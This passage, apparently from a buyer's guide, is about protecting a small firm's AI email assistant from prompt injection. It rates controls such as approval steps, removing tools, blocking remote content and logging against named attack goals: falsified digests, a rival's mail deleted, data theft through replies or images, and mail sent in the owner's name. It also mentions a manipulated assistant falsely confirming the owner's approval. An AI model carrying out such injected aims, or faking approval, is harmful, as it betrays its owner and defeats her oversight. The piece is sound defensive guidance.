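Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap between 60% and 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, so participants had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, which is closer to what Brandt would face if an attack came once a year. But a programming command is harder to judge than an email with a recipient and a body. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automatic check works better than manual approval.

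Both results support asking the owner less often and showing her something she can judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to ask less often. The software always blocks certain dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks about the rest, based on how much harm an action could do and whether someone can undo it.

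The software must enforce the owner's approval. Considus lets the assistant itself confirm that the owner has agreed, and acknowledges that a manipulated assistant could give a false confirmation.

Buyers should also check the current defaults. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement doesn't mention email tools, so Brandt would need to confirm that Claude still asks her before sending mail.

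### Blocking remote content, and undoing damage

If the software shows the assistant's answer without loading outside images, an injected image address can't carry mail to an attacker. The assistant's own browsing needs a similar limit. Meta suggests letting a travel assistant open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it built itself. These controls work against theft through the web, but they don't stop the assistant from including private mail in a reply or a false amount in a digest. They also prevent the owner from seeing outside images in answers and the assistant from reading documents that suppliers share through links.

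Logs and undo help after an attack. A useful log records every tool call, the messages the model had read before the call, and whether the owner or the assistant started the action. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit the log. With such a record, Carrow could restore a deleted quotation, remove a false memory and find out which email was responsible. But Carrow can't take back a price that Borrum has already read. Someone also has to check the log before the mail service empties the trash.

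### Which controls cover which goals

The ratings below are judgements based on published evidence, not test results. "Strong" means software can block most known methods if the owner accepts the restriction. "Some" means the control reduces the risk, but a determined attacker may get past it. "Later" means the control helps the owner find or repair the damage.

| Control | False verdict | Lasting trust | Rival's mail deleted | Rival played down, or false digest | Theft by reply | Theft through the web | Mail in the owner's name |
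|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden content | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Detecting injections | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| A model trained to resist | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Removing tools, including memory | None | Strong | Strong | None | Strong | Some | Strong |
| Limiting recipients | None | None | None | None | Some | None | Some |
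| Planning before reading (CaMeL) | None | Some | Strong | None | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Checking claims against records | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Approval steps | None | Some | Some | None | Some | None | Some |
| Blocking remote content | None | None | None | None | None | Strong | None |
| Logging and undo | Later | Later | Later | Later | Later, but can't recall it | Later, but can't recall it | Later, but can't recall it |

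No control works well against a false verdict or a false digest. Removing the assistant's tools is the most effective control against the other goals, and Brandt can do it without waiting for a better model.

### A configuration for Carrow Pumps

Brandt could keep most of what her assistant does now by dividing the work into separate runs with different permissions.

When preparing the morning digest, the assistant can read new mail but can't send, delete, browse, create rules or write to memory. It summarises each message separately, and the software adds the sender's address and a link to the original. The digest doesn't load images or make links from emails clickable. In Meta's terms, the assistant has A (untrusted input) and B (access to private data) but not C (the ability to change state or communicate externally).

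Carrow keeps its list of suppliers' trusted domains and bank details in its purchasing records, which the assistant can read but not change. The software checks each invoice against this list. If an email announces a new domain or account, someone calls the supplier on a number from the contract.

**Filtering.** The assistant can suggest that a message is junk, and the software moves it to a review folder. The assistant can't use the trash or the spam folder. Mail from listed suppliers stays in the inbox. Brandt looks through the review folder once a week, mainly to find offers from new suppliers.

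For routine questions about orders, the assistant only picks out the order number. Ordinary software confirms that the order belongs to the company that asked, takes the delivery date from Carrow's records and fills in a fixed reply. The reply has no place for prices, so Aldine's can't get into it, and it can go out without approval.

For everything else, the assistant writes a draft from the current conversation alone, and Brandt approves it after seeing the full address and text. If there are three or four drafts a day, she has a reasonable chance of reading each one properly.

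She gives up automatic deletion and free-form replies sent while she is away. She also has to spend time on the review folder, and Carrow has to pay someone to connect its order and supplier records.

The digest could still describe Borrum's offer too favourably or leave out an important condition in Aldine's. Before awarding next year's contract, Brandt should therefore list the suppliers she invited, open each quotation herself and call any supplier whose offer is missing.
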